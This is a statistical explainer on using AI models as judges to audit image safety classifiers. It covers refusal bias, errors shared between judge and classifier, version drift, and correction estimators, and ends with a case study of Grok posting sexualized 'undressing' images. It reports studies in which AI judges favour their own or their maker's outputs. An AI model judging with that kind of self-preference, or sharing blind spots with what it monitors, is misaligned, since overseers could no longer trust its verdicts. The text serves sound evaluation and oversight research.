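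A judge's refusal rate can also depend on who is in the picture. *VISTA* (2026) reports that the open model Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of questions about Asian people and 35.4% of those about Black people, while GPT-4o-mini refused at most 1.6% for any group. In a fairness audit, a judge like Qwen2-VL would answer for very different shares of each group's pictures, so each group needs its own bounds.

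Repeating a refused request may produce an answer. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) repeated identical image requests five times and found that refusals were inconsistent. Testers who retry should fix the number of attempts in advance and apply it to every refused picture, because retrying only selected pictures would add another bias.

### Errors that the judge shares with the classifier

Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictures are unsafe and the classifier misses 20 of them. The table shows what different judges would report.

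| Judge's errors | Pictures the judge calls unsafe | Of these, passed by the classifier | Reported false negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Overlooks 10 of the classifier's 20 misses | 90 | 10 | 11% |
| Overlooks 2 of those misses and 8 other unsafe pictures | 90 | 18 | 20% |
| Wrongly calls 18 safe pictures unsafe, all passed by the classifier | 118 | 38 | 32% |

The judges in the second and third rows both miss ten unsafe pictures. Only the judge that misses the same pictures as the classifier biases the result, because each shared mistake makes a classifier miss look like a correct decision.

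A judge that mislabels safe pictures as unsafe raises the reported miss rate, even if its errors are independent of the classifier's. If the judge mislabels 18 safe pictures at random, a classifier that correctly passes 95% of safe pictures would pass about 17 of them, and all 17 would count as misses.

A common measure of shared error is the correlation φ, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. If the classifier misses a share f of the unsafe pictures, the judge misses a share j, and both miss a share b, then

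φ = (b − fj)/√(f(1 − f) × j(1 − j))

In the second row of the table, φ is (0.10 − 0.02)/0.12, or 0.67.

In UnsafeBench, Qu and colleagues found 58 hateful pictures that both Q16 and GPT-4V passed as safe. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the miss rates reported earlier (30.6% and 14.4%) imply that both would miss only 4.4% of hateful pictures. At that rate, 58 shared misses would require about 1,300 hateful pictures, nearly a third of all the unsafe pictures in the benchmark. Hateful pictures are only one of its 11 categories, so the overlap is probably well above chance. If GPT-4V had judged Q16, it would have counted all 58 misses as correct decisions.

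The most direct measurements of φ between models come from text tasks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The average φ between two models was 0.39. At that level, the judge in the example would overlook about seven of the classifier's 20 misses, and the measured false negative rate would be about 14%.

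Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is roughly

k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

This is the same calculation as the effective sample size for near-duplicate pictures. Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. People disagree about many of the sentences used, so the correlation may be lower on clear-cut pictures.

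More accurate judges from different companies can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. The overlap was larger between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors across vendors, and these persisted with each vendor's higher-tier model.

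Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and understated that of stronger ones. A judge that gets a question wrong can't give credit for the correct answer. It could likewise underrate an image safety classifier that is better than it is, so a general-purpose judge is a poor choice for testing a very good specialised classifier.

Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. Lipphardt and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude and human annotators judge whether pairs of Gemini replies conveyed similar information. The kappa between the two models was 0.85, but only 0.30 between either model and the humans. For images, *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) describes a dataset that keeps a picture's label only if GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o, both from OpenAI, agree on it. This removes mistakes that only one model makes, but it keeps the mistakes they share and drops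 the pictures they disagree on.

Reviewing only the pictures on which the classifier and the judge disagree can't reveal the errors they share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) makes the general point that consistent shared errors leave no contradiction to detect. To find unsafe pictures that both models missed, people have to label a random sample of the pictures that both called safe.

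Such a sample has to be large. In the second row of the table, if the classifier flags no safe pictures, both models label 910 pictures safe, and ten of these are unsafe. A random sample of 300 would contain about three of the unsafe pictures. The Wilson interval for three in 300 corresponds to between three and 26 shared misses among the 910, so the false negative rate could be from 14% to 31%.

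### When the judge's standards replace the policy

A judge may apply standards from its training instead of the policy in its instructions. If its standards are stricter than the policy, it labels some permitted pictures unsafe. When the classifier correctly passes those pictures, the judge counts a miss, and when the classifier wrongly flags them, the judge counts the flag as correct. A judge that is too lenient labels some prohibited pictures safe, so it counts correct flags on those pictures as wrong and misses as correct passes.

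A very permissive policy makes a judge's own standards easy to detect. Under the most permissive policy from Piao and colleagues, every flag was a mistake, yet the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B flagged 53% of the pictures and another, GLM-4V-9B, flagged all of them. Llama Guard flagged nothing under that policy, but it also caught none of the unsafe pictures under the strictest one.

These were all open models, but the Policy Shift Scores in the previous section suggest that proprietary models have a similar problem. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 gave the right answer under both policies for only about half of the pairs. Before using a judge, a tester can run it on a few dozen pictures with one policy that allows everything and another that bans something harmless, such as bicycles. If the judge keeps giving its usual answers, it is not following the instructions.

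A judge's labels also depend on how detailed its instructions are. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 500 generated pictures, such as forged records and diagrams of dangerous procedures, that people had confirmed were harmful because of what they could be used for. GPT-5.4 caught 62.6% of them with a general safety policy and 90.8% with separate conditions for each kind of harm. It flagged none of 200 harmless pictures under either set of instructions.

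As a judge, GPT-5.4 would have found 313 unsafe pictures with the general policy and 454 with the detailed conditions. If a classifier missed most of the additional 141, its measured false negative rate would rise sharply just because the judge's instructions had changed. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording, since the detailed conditions also contain more information about what counts as harmful. They cover the same five kinds of harm that Zhu and colleagues used to build the benchmark, so the gain may be smaller on other pictures.

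A tester can measure the effect of wording by writing several versions of the instructions that mean the same thing and running each on the same pictures. The tester should report the spread in the resulting failure rates next to the confidence interval.

The choice of judge can matter even more than the wording. Lipphardt and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 the same instructions for comparing ChatGPT's replies. GPT-4o rated the website's reply as more restricted for 18% of the statements, Claude for 78%, and human annotators for 3%. All of them rated the website as more restrictive overall than the programming interface, so the direction of the result was much more reliable than its size. *Model-Dependent Moderation*, by Fasching and Lelkes, which also used text rather than images, likewise found that the verdict on hate speech depends heavily on which of seven moderation systems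 is used.

### Judging one's own family and one's own company

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to give better marks to output from its own model. It can't affect the labels on ordinary photographs if the judge never sees the classifier's answers. It could affect the results when the judge assesses pictures from its maker's image generator, or when it reads a classifier's written explanation and decides whether the verdict is right. A judge that is too lenient about those pictures would make the generator look safer and would undercount the filter's misses.

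The evidence involving images concerns captions, not safety verdicts. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 models write captions for 4,500 pictures and score each other's captions as well as their own. High marks for a model's own captions don't prove bias, because the captions may be good or the judge may be generous to everyone. Koyama and colleagues therefore adjusted the scores in two steps:

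1. They compared the judge's average score for each model with its scores for the other models, which removes general generosity.
2. They compared the result with the other judges' scores for the same model, which removes differences in caption quality.

All 12 models still favoured their own captions, and the bias was relatively strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some also favoured captions from other models in the same family. The adjusted scores measure how much a judge stands out from the others, not how many yes-or-no verdicts would change.

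Text studies give mixed results on whether judges favor their own answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores even after accounting for quality, while Llama 3 8B gave its own lower scores. *CAREBench* (2026) found no strong self-preference when leading models graded responses for child-safety failures.

The simplest check is to replace the judge that comes from the same vendor as the product. *AURA-Eval* (2026) did this for four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using 250 records of AI agents at work for each model. Replacing the same-vendor judge with DeepSeek-V4-Pro changed the share of records rated safe by at most two percentage points, and none of the four differences was statistically significant. A sample of this size could still miss a small bias.

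A judge might also favour the company that made it. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that some AI systems play down their creators' controversies, but when models from seven companies acted as judges, none significantly favoured its own company. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), however, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were told that they were either themselves or a rival, and in 20 of 24 tests the model gave a higher rating to the job candidate or product aligned with its assigned identity. Some of these tests concerned the safety of medical chatbots. Testers can reduce this risk by removing company names from the instructions. They can also remove logos and visible watermarks from the pictures if this doesn't affect the correct label.

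*FVH-Bench* provides a limited check for pictures. Zhu and colleagues rated the output of 11 image generators by averaging scores from GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 received the highest score for producing the requested harm, so having an OpenAI model on the panel did not hide the problem. On a sample of 300 pictures, the panel's scores correlated with human ratings at between 0.89 and 0.94. Because the scores are averaged, they don't show whether the OpenAI judge was more lenient than the other two.

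A company that tests its own product has a conflict of interest even if the judge model is impartial. The company chooses the pictures, the judge and its instructions, and decides what to publish. Its judge and its filter may also share training data and therefore blind spots. In OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.0, described earlier, the checks missed 27 of the 685 pictures that an automated grader judged unsafe, or 3.9%. If the grader and the checks had both missed another 30 unsafe pictures, the true rate would have been 57/715, or 8.0%. The published counts can't rule this out, but an outside group could check by having people label a random sample of the pictures that both the grader and the checks passed.

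### A judge that changes between tests

Vendors regularly replace their models, and a new version can label the same pictures differently. Nowicki and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked 88 pictures, while Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 blocked none. If a tester counted refusals as "unsafe" and switched from Gemini 2.5 Flash to either Gemini 3 model, the measured share of unsafe pictures would fall because of the switch alone.

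Updates to models that judge text change their scores as well as their refusals. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of old and new models that marked essays. Measured severity moved 45 points in one direction between Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, then 133 points in the other between 4.5 and 4.6. A tester therefore can't assume each new version is a little stricter than the last and adjust for it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) scored a fixed set of proposals with Mistral-Small 3.1 and then 3.2. The update replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, and the new version gave 93% of all proposals the same score.

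Asking for a dated version of a model reduces the risk of an unannounced change but may not remove it. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used the GPT-4o version dated 6 August 2024 to evaluate text-based AI agents. An effect that was strong in eight runs in May 2026 was absent from all eight runs in June, although the procedure and model name were the same. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation, but this is an inference from one case, and a change in the software that runs the model might have the same effect.

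Companies also change their moderation rules without explanation, so Dai, Lurie and colleagues built a system that tracks text models' refusals over time, described in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*.

A fixed set of pictures with human labels is the best protection against updates to the judge. The tester sends the set to the judge before and after each round of testing and compares the judge's two sets of labels with McNemar's test. Running the set twice on the same day shows how much the labels vary without an update.

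If a measured false negative rate has already changed, stored pictures, decisions and labels can show why. Suppose it rose from 5% in March to 8% in June on the same pictures:

| | Judge's labels from March | Judge's labels from June |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's decisions from March | 5% | 8% |
| Classifier's decisions from June | 5% | 8% |

The rate depends only on which labels the tester uses, so the judge changed and the classifier did not. If the rows differed instead of the columns, the classifier would have changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) develops a statistical method for telling these cases apart in text evaluations. It simulates some changes by giving the same judge stricter instructions. A tester who keeps only the final percentages can't make the comparison, because the old judge may no longer be available to rerun.

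## How can a judge's errors be corrected?

A tester who knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake can remove the effect of those mistakes from a measured rate. To find those error rates, the tester needs a calibration set, meaning pictures that both people and the judge have labelled. When unsafe pictures are rare, though, correcting a judge's errors can take as many human labels as measuring the rate without a judge.

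### From the flag rate to the true rate

Let θ be the true share of unsafe pictures in a collection. The judge's flag rate is the share of pictures it calls unsafe. It includes the unsafe pictures that the judge recognises and the safe ones that it mislabels:

flag rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

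Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula, now known as the Rogan-Gladen estimator, for medical screening tests in 1978. The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to the truth.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, so J is 0.85. If it flags 8% of a collection, the corrected rate is 0.03/0.85, or 3.5%. If it flags 3%, the corrected rate is −0.02/0.85, or −2.4%, which is impossible. This judge should flag about 5% of a collection that contains no unsafe pictures, so a flag rate of 3% means either that the judge flagged unusually few pictures by chance or that its specificity on these pictures is higher than 0.95. In both cases, the data can't distinguish the true rate from zero.

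When unsafe pictures are rare, a small error in the specificity causes a large error in the estimated rate. If 0.1% of the pictures are unsafe, the same judge flags 5.085% of all pictures, and the unsafe ones account for only 0.09 points of that. If the specificity is really 0.949 but the formula uses 0.95, the estimate is 0.22%, more than twice the true rate. To estimate the 0.1% rate to within half its value, people would have to label about a million safe pictures just to measure the specificity precisely enough. With a specificity of 99.9%, they would need to label about 19,000. Estimating the rate equally precisely from human labels alone takes about 15,000 random pictures.

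### The interval and the calibration set

A confidence interval for the corrected rate has to allow for chance in the calibration set as well as in the test set. Lee and colleagues use this standard error:

(1/J) × √[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − θ)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + θ² × se(1 − se)/m₁]

The judge alone labels n pictures and flags a share f of them. The calibration set has m₀ safe and m₁ unsafe pictures, and sp and se are the specificity and sensitivity measured on it. Before calculating the interval, Lee and colleagues add a few imaginary pictures to each count, much as in the Wilson interval. They also shift the centre slightly and cut the interval off at 0 and 1.

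Suppose the judge flags 8% of 10,000 pictures, and the calibration set has 200 safe and 200 unsafe pictures. With the sensitivity and specificity above, the 95% interval for the corrected rate runs from 0% to 6.5%. About 97% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity, so running the judge on more pictures would barely narrow the interval.

Dividing the calibration set differently does help. Lee and colleagues show that, for an accurate judge, the best ratio of safe to unsafe pictures is roughly

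m₀/m₁ = (1/f − 1) × √[(1 − sp)/(1 − se)]

In the example, this ratio is about 8 to 1, or 356 safe and 44 unsafe pictures. The interval narrows to between 0.5% and 6.1% and no longer includes zero. The tester can estimate the error rates used in this formula from a small pilot, such as ten pictures of each kind. But nobody knows which pictures are unsafe until people have labelled them. If 3.5% are unsafe, finding 44 by random sampling means labelling about 1,250 pictures.

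Lee and colleagues also give an example in which about 200 human-labelled items narrow the interval to less than 0.1, or ten percentage points, but this figure is a poor basis for planning. The example assumes unlimited test data, a flag rate of 30%, a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7, and equal numbers of both kinds of item. These values make the corrected rate exactly zero, so cutting the interval off at zero removes half of it. Even so, their formula gives an interval from 0% to 13% with 100 items of each kind, and the interval falls below ten points only with nearly 200 of each. At a flag rate of 50%, 100 of each give an interval 21 points wide.

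### Does the judge save any human work?

The people who label a calibration set could instead label a random sample of the test pictures and estimate the rate without a judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than this for the same number of human labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, it doesn't help at any true rate unless both are above 85%. At a true rate of 1%, both have to be above 99%. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on human preferences between chatbot replies was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

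*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison for models that checked each other's answers to multiple-choice questions. Only six of 56 pairings saved human labels on a text benchmark, and no pairing did on a benchmark with pictures. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it checked GPT-5.5's answers, yet calibrating it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. Most of the answers were correct, so a judge could often be right without being good at spotting the wrong ones.

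### Prediction-powered inference

Both of those comparisons use the Rogan-Gladen correction. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) gets by without sensitivity and specificity. It measures the judge's average error on a random sample of the collection and subtracts it:

estimate = judge's flag rate on the large set − (judge's flag rate − human rate) on the calibration set

The human rate is the share of pictures that people call unsafe. Suppose the judge flags 8.0% of 10,000 pictures. People and the judge both label another 400, drawn at random from the same collection:

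| | People say unsafe | People say safe |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 14 | 20 |
| Judge doesn't flag | 2 | 364 |

The judge flags 34 of the 400 (8.5%), and people call 16 unsafe (4.0%). The judge's rate is 4.5 points too high, so the PPI estimate is 8.0 − 4.5 = 3.5%.

PPI relies fully on the judge, which is a mistake if the judge is poor. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human rate and uses the judge only to adjust it:

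estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's flag rate on the large set − judge's flag rate on the calibration set)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value depends on how well the judge's label predicts whether a picture is unsafe. In the calibration set, 41.2% of the flagged pictures are unsafe, compared with 0.5% of the others. Multiplying the difference, 0.406, by 10,000/10,400 gives a λ of 0.39. The calibration set happened to contain a slightly higher share of flagged pictures (8.5%) than the large set (8.0%), so PPI++ lowers the human rate from 4.0% to 4.0 + 0.39 × (8.0 − 8.5) = 3.8%.

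| Method | Estimate | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, uncorrected | 8.0% | 0.27 |
| Human labels only | 4.0% | 0.98 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 3.4% | 1.41 |
| PPI | 3.5% | 1.18 |
| PPI++ | 3.8% | 0.81 |

The uncorrected judge has the smallest standard error but by far the worst estimate. Rogan-Gladen and PPI are both less precise than the 400 human labels alone. PPI++ is as precise as about 590 human labels would be, so using this judge improves precision as much as adding about 190 labels.

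### Which estimator to prefer

Two papers from 2026 found different weaknesses in the Rogan-Gladen approach that Lee and colleagues recommend. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that in large samples, PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge that is better than chance, and that PPI++ with the best λ has the smallest variance possible. For the proof, they assumed that the calibration set is a random subset of the collection.

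In simulations by Chen and colleagues, the gap between the two methods was largest for weak judges. With a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals. Chen and colleagues then used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to judge which of two chatbot replies people had preferred, with human labels for a random 10% of the comparisons. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan-Gladen, which is almost useless for a rate between 0 and 1. But a simple interval from the human labels alone, of which there were only 41 to 49 for each pair of chatbots, would be about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so judges this weak added nothing to the human labels.

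The advantage of Rogan-Gladen is that it can handle a calibration set whose mix of safe and unsafe pictures differs from that of the pictures being measured. Suppose the calibration set is a benchmark in which half the pictures are unsafe. The judge from the first example would flag 47.5% of it, 2.5 points too few. PPI would add those 2.5 points to the 8% flag rate and report 10.5%, when the true rate is 3.5%. Rogan-Gladen would still give 3.5%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. Chen and colleagues left such shifts to future work.

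Rogan-Gladen copes with the different mix only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when they aren't. Two judges marked answers by two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions in mathematics and biology. These are the estimated differences in accuracy (Gemma minus Qwen), in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge:

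| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one calibration set for both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Rogan-Gladen, a set for each model | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++, a set for each model | −0.9 | +14.9 |

With a shared calibration set, the correction made the result worse in both subjects. In biology, the 95% interval ran from −49 to −19, entirely on the wrong side of zero, so the estimate ranked the worse model higher. The correction divides by Youden's J, which was 0.09 for Gemma's biology answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, and a small J magnifies any mismatch. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the difference, and its interval, from 5.9 to 23.7, missed the true value.

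Checking the judge's quality would have given a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the difference in J between the two models could have been due to chance. Fiedler also shows that PPI++ loses its advantage if it uses a calibration set from another model. Removing the resulting bias requires setting λ = 1/J, which turns PPI++ into the Rogan-Gladen estimator.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derived the size of the error when a tester carries sensitivity and specificity over from another set:

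bias = [θ × (se′ − se) + (1 − θ) × (sp − sp′)]/J

The values se, sp and J come from the calibration set, while se′ and sp′ are the true values for the new set. If the specificity is 0.95 in the calibration set but 0.93 on the new pictures, the 3.5% in the first example becomes 5.8%. In a partly simulated comparison of four AI agents, nominal 95% intervals from Rogan-Gladen contained the true success rate 1.6% of the time, while intervals based on human labels for a random sample of each agent's work contained it 94% to 95% of the time.

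The disagreement is therefore mostly about where the calibration set comes from. PPI++ is the better choice when the set is a random sample of the pictures under test. If the set was made elsewhere, only Rogan-Gladen can handle the different mix, but it depends on an assumption that can't be checked without labelling some of the new pictures. A tester who labels them anyway might as well use them for PPI++.

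With very few human labels, a third approach may be more accurate than either. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but keep the error rates within a range that the human labels make plausible. This adds some bias but reduces random variation. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% when they also grouped items by the judge's confidence. A tester who gets only labels from the judge can't group pictures that way.

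### Correcting a false negative rate

A classifier's false negative rate is harder to correct than the share of unsafe pictures. The judge's labels determine the counts of both misses and unsafe pictures, and the judge tends to overlook the same pictures as the classifier, as the previous section showed. In the invented example below, 500 of the collection's 10,000 pictures are unsafe. The classifier misses 100 of these, so its actual false negative rate is 20%.

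| | Pictures | Truly unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 470 | 390 |
| Only the classifier flags | 130 | 10 |
| Only the judge flags | 455 | 60 |
| Neither flags | 8,945 | 40 |

The judge labelled 925 pictures unsafe, and the classifier passed 455 of them, so the uncorrected false negative rate is 455/925, or 49%. Most of those apparent misses are safe pictures that the judge mislabelled.

The judge's overall sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity 0.95, as before. The Rogan-Gladen formula gives (925 − 0.05 × 10,000)/0.85 = 500 unsafe pictures, which is correct. But for the 9,400 pictures that the classifier passed, it gives (455 − 0.05 × 9,400)/0.85, or about −18 unsafe pictures, which makes the corrected false negative rate −3.5%. The formula fails here, even with exact overall error rates, because the judge recognises 97.5% of the unsafe pictures that the classifier catches but only 60%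 of those it misses. The judge's specificity also differs between the pictures the classifier flagged and those it passed.

Applying PPI separately to the misses and to the unsafe pictures avoids the assumption of constant error rates. But a random calibration set of 400 pictures would contain only about four misses, so the result would be very imprecise.

### Sampling the four agreement cells

A better method is to have people label a random sample from each of the four cells in the table, with more labels where they are most useful. Multiplying the share they find unsafe by the size of the cell gives an estimate for that cell. With 1,000 human labels, the result could be:

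| | Pictures | People label | Found unsafe | Estimated unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 470 | 94 | 78 | 390 |
| Only the classifier flags | 130 | 65 | 5 | 10 |
| Only the judge flags | 455 | 182 | 24 | 60 |
| Neither flags | 8,945 | 659 | 3 | 41 |

The classifier missed the unsafe pictures in the last two rows, so the estimated false negative rate is (60 + 41)/(390 + 10 + 60 + 41), or 20.2%.

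This is stratified sampling with the classifier's and the judge's decisions as the strata. It makes no assumption about how accurate the judge is or whether its errors resemble the classifier's. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a similar procedure for text, in which people rated extra examples from a judge's rare categories and the analysis weighted each category by its true share. The estimator that Ameur and colleagues recommend is more general and weights the human labels as in importance sampling.

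A good judge makes this method more efficient because it concentrates many of the misses in a small cell. In the example, the standard error of the number of misses is about 24 pictures. Without the judge, the same 841 labels spread at random over all the passed pictures would give a standard error of about 32, and reducing it to about 24 would take about 1,350 labels.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the pictures that neither the classifier nor the judge flags. The Wilson interval for three unsafe pictures in 659 corresponds to between 14 and 119 unsafe pictures in that cell. Even if the other three estimates were exact, the false negative rate could be from 16% to 31%. Human mistakes also matter most in this cell, so a second check of the pictures labelled unsafe is especially useful.

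The tester can put the judge's refusals in two more cells, one for pictures the classifier flagged and one for pictures it passed. People then label a sample from each cell, so the tester doesn't have to decide how to count refusals.

Testers should also decide the number of labels in advance, because ordinary intervals become unreliable if testers keep labelling until the interval looks convincing. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 evaluations with a check after every item, up to 3,000 items. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true rate at every check in 53.5% of the evaluations. A confidence sequence, a wider kind of interval designed for repeated checks, did so in 99.5%.

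### A judge that flags nothing

No formula can extract information from a judge that gives every picture the same label. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a similar case, an automatic quality check for a text-based agent that takes food and drink orders. The check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them. With a flag rate of zero, the numerator of the Rogan-Gladen formula is specificity − 1, so the corrected rate can't be above zero, whatever the sensitivity.

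PPI fails less badly. If the judge flags nothing in either set, the PPI estimate equals the human rate, so the judge neither harms nor improves the estimate. The four agreement cells likewise reduce to two, one for the pictures the classifier flagged and one for those it passed.

The cause in this case was mostly the system around the judge. In 125 of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug, but the final check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, so the notes had no effect. The scoring form also had no category for many of the defects, and 113 of 114 notes about order confirmations or shopping carts were filed under "brand voice". An image judge could fail the same way if its answer form has no category for something such as forged documents. When a judge flags nothing, a tester should read its written explanations and submit a few obviously unsafe pictures before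 concluding that the judge can't recognise them.

### Correction without human labels

Latent class models estimate the true rate and the judges' error rates from the judges' labels alone. The approach goes back at least to Dawid and Skene in 1979. It treats the correct label as a hidden variable and assumes conditional independence, which means that one judge's mistakes are unrelated to another's among the unsafe pictures, and also among the safe ones. Under this assumption, any tendency of two judges to flag the same pictures must come from the pictures' correct labels.

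For judges 1 and 2, let c₁₂ be the share of pictures that both flag minus the product of their flag rates. Under conditional independence,

c₁₂ = θ(1 − θ) × J₁ × J₂

Two judges are not enough to find θ, but three are. Let T be the average product of the three judges' deviations from their own flag rates, where a flag counts as 1 and a pass as 0. Combining T with the three pairwise values cancels the judges' accuracies:

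T²/(c₁₂ × c₁₃ × c₂₃) = (1 − 2θ)²/(θ(1 − θ))

If the pairwise values are 0.0504, 0.0432 and 0.0378, and T is 0.0242, the left side is 7.11, which fits a true rate of either 10% or 90%. If every judge is better than chance, a positive T means the true rate is 10%.

The result depends entirely on conditional independence. Suppose the three judges are copies of one model that always gives the same answer, and they flag 8% of pictures when only 3.5% are unsafe. The formula then estimates that 8% of pictures are unsafe and that all three judges are perfect, because judges with independent errors would always agree only if they made no errors.

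Real judges fall between these extremes, but their errors are usually too correlated to treat as independent. Kohli's nine judges were worth only about two independent votes. Asking one model repeatedly is no better. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that conditional independence failed for every model and prompt tested, and that ten ratings carried as much information as one or two independent ones. As a result, standard latent class models underestimated error rates and gave intervals that were too narrow. Adding a parameter for the correlation brought the intervals' coverage close to the intended level on part of the data.

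If the classifier under test is one of the three judges, the model can estimate the classifier's false negative rate without any human labels. The estimate will be too low, however, if the other two judges miss the same unsafe pictures as the classifier, because the model will then count those pictures as safe.

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that without the independence assumption, if the judges' errors can be related in any way and there is no outside information about their accuracy, every true rate from 0% to 100% fits the data, however many judges there are. This holds even if judges are assumed to flag unsafe pictures at least as often as safe ones.

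Even rough limits on a judge's accuracy help much more. If human labels show that the sensitivity is at least a and the specificity at least b, then

(flag rate + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ flag rate/a

If a judge has a flag rate of 8%, a sensitivity of at least 0.85 and a specificity of at least 0.93, the true rate is between 1.1% and 9.4%. That range is wide, but it holds even if the judge shares all its errors with other models.

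Ameur and colleagues compared the alternatives in simulations. As the dependence between three judges increased, the average error of the latent class estimate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points. With human labels for a random 10% of the items, the average error stayed below one point throughout. They recommend using random human labels by default, and using panels of judges only to check how much the result depends on the assumptions.

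## Why did three counts of Grok's sexualized pictures differ?

In January 2026, three groups estimated that 53%, at least 41% and 65% of the pictures posted by Grok, a chatbot on the social network X, were sexualized. Much of the difference comes from what each group counted. None of the figures is a false negative rate, because the groups saw only the pictures that Grok had posted, not the requests it had refused.

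### Three tests of one product

xAI owns both Grok and X. In late December 2025, many users began asking Grok's public account to undress people in photographs. Grok posted its pictures publicly, so outsiders could collect them without xAI's help.

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), written for the European non-profit AI Forensics, collected about 20,000 of these pictures and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer questions about each one, including whether it showed a person in minimal attire. For their New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used one model to find pictures of women and another to decide whether a picture was sexual. The two were probably Grounding DINO, an open object detector, and OpenAI's moderation model, because the article links to the detector and to OpenAI's moderation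 guide. The third estimate is from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

| | Bouchaud | Conger and colleagues | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures classified | About 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| Dates | 25 December to 1 January | 1 to 7 January, extrapolated to 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
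| What counted | A person in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | A sexualized picture of a woman | A photorealistic person in a sexual pose or situation, or in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or a picture with sexual fluids |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Two models in sequence | An AI tool with an F1 of 95% |
| Human check | 100 pictures | A selection | Pictures that seemed to show sexualized children |
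| Result | 53% | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | None | 1.8 million of 4.4 million | 3.0 million of 4.6 million |

### Chance can't explain the gap

With 20,000 pictures, the 95% interval for the Center's 65% runs from 64.3% to 65.6%. The interval for Bouchaud's 53% is about as narrow, and the interval for the Times figure is even narrower.

Pictures made for the same user tend to be alike, which widens the intervals, but not nearly enough to explain a 12-point gap between two samples of 20,000. For chance to produce that gap, clustering would have to increase the variance about 160 times, and Bouchaud's pictures came from 8,500 users, fewer than three per user on average.

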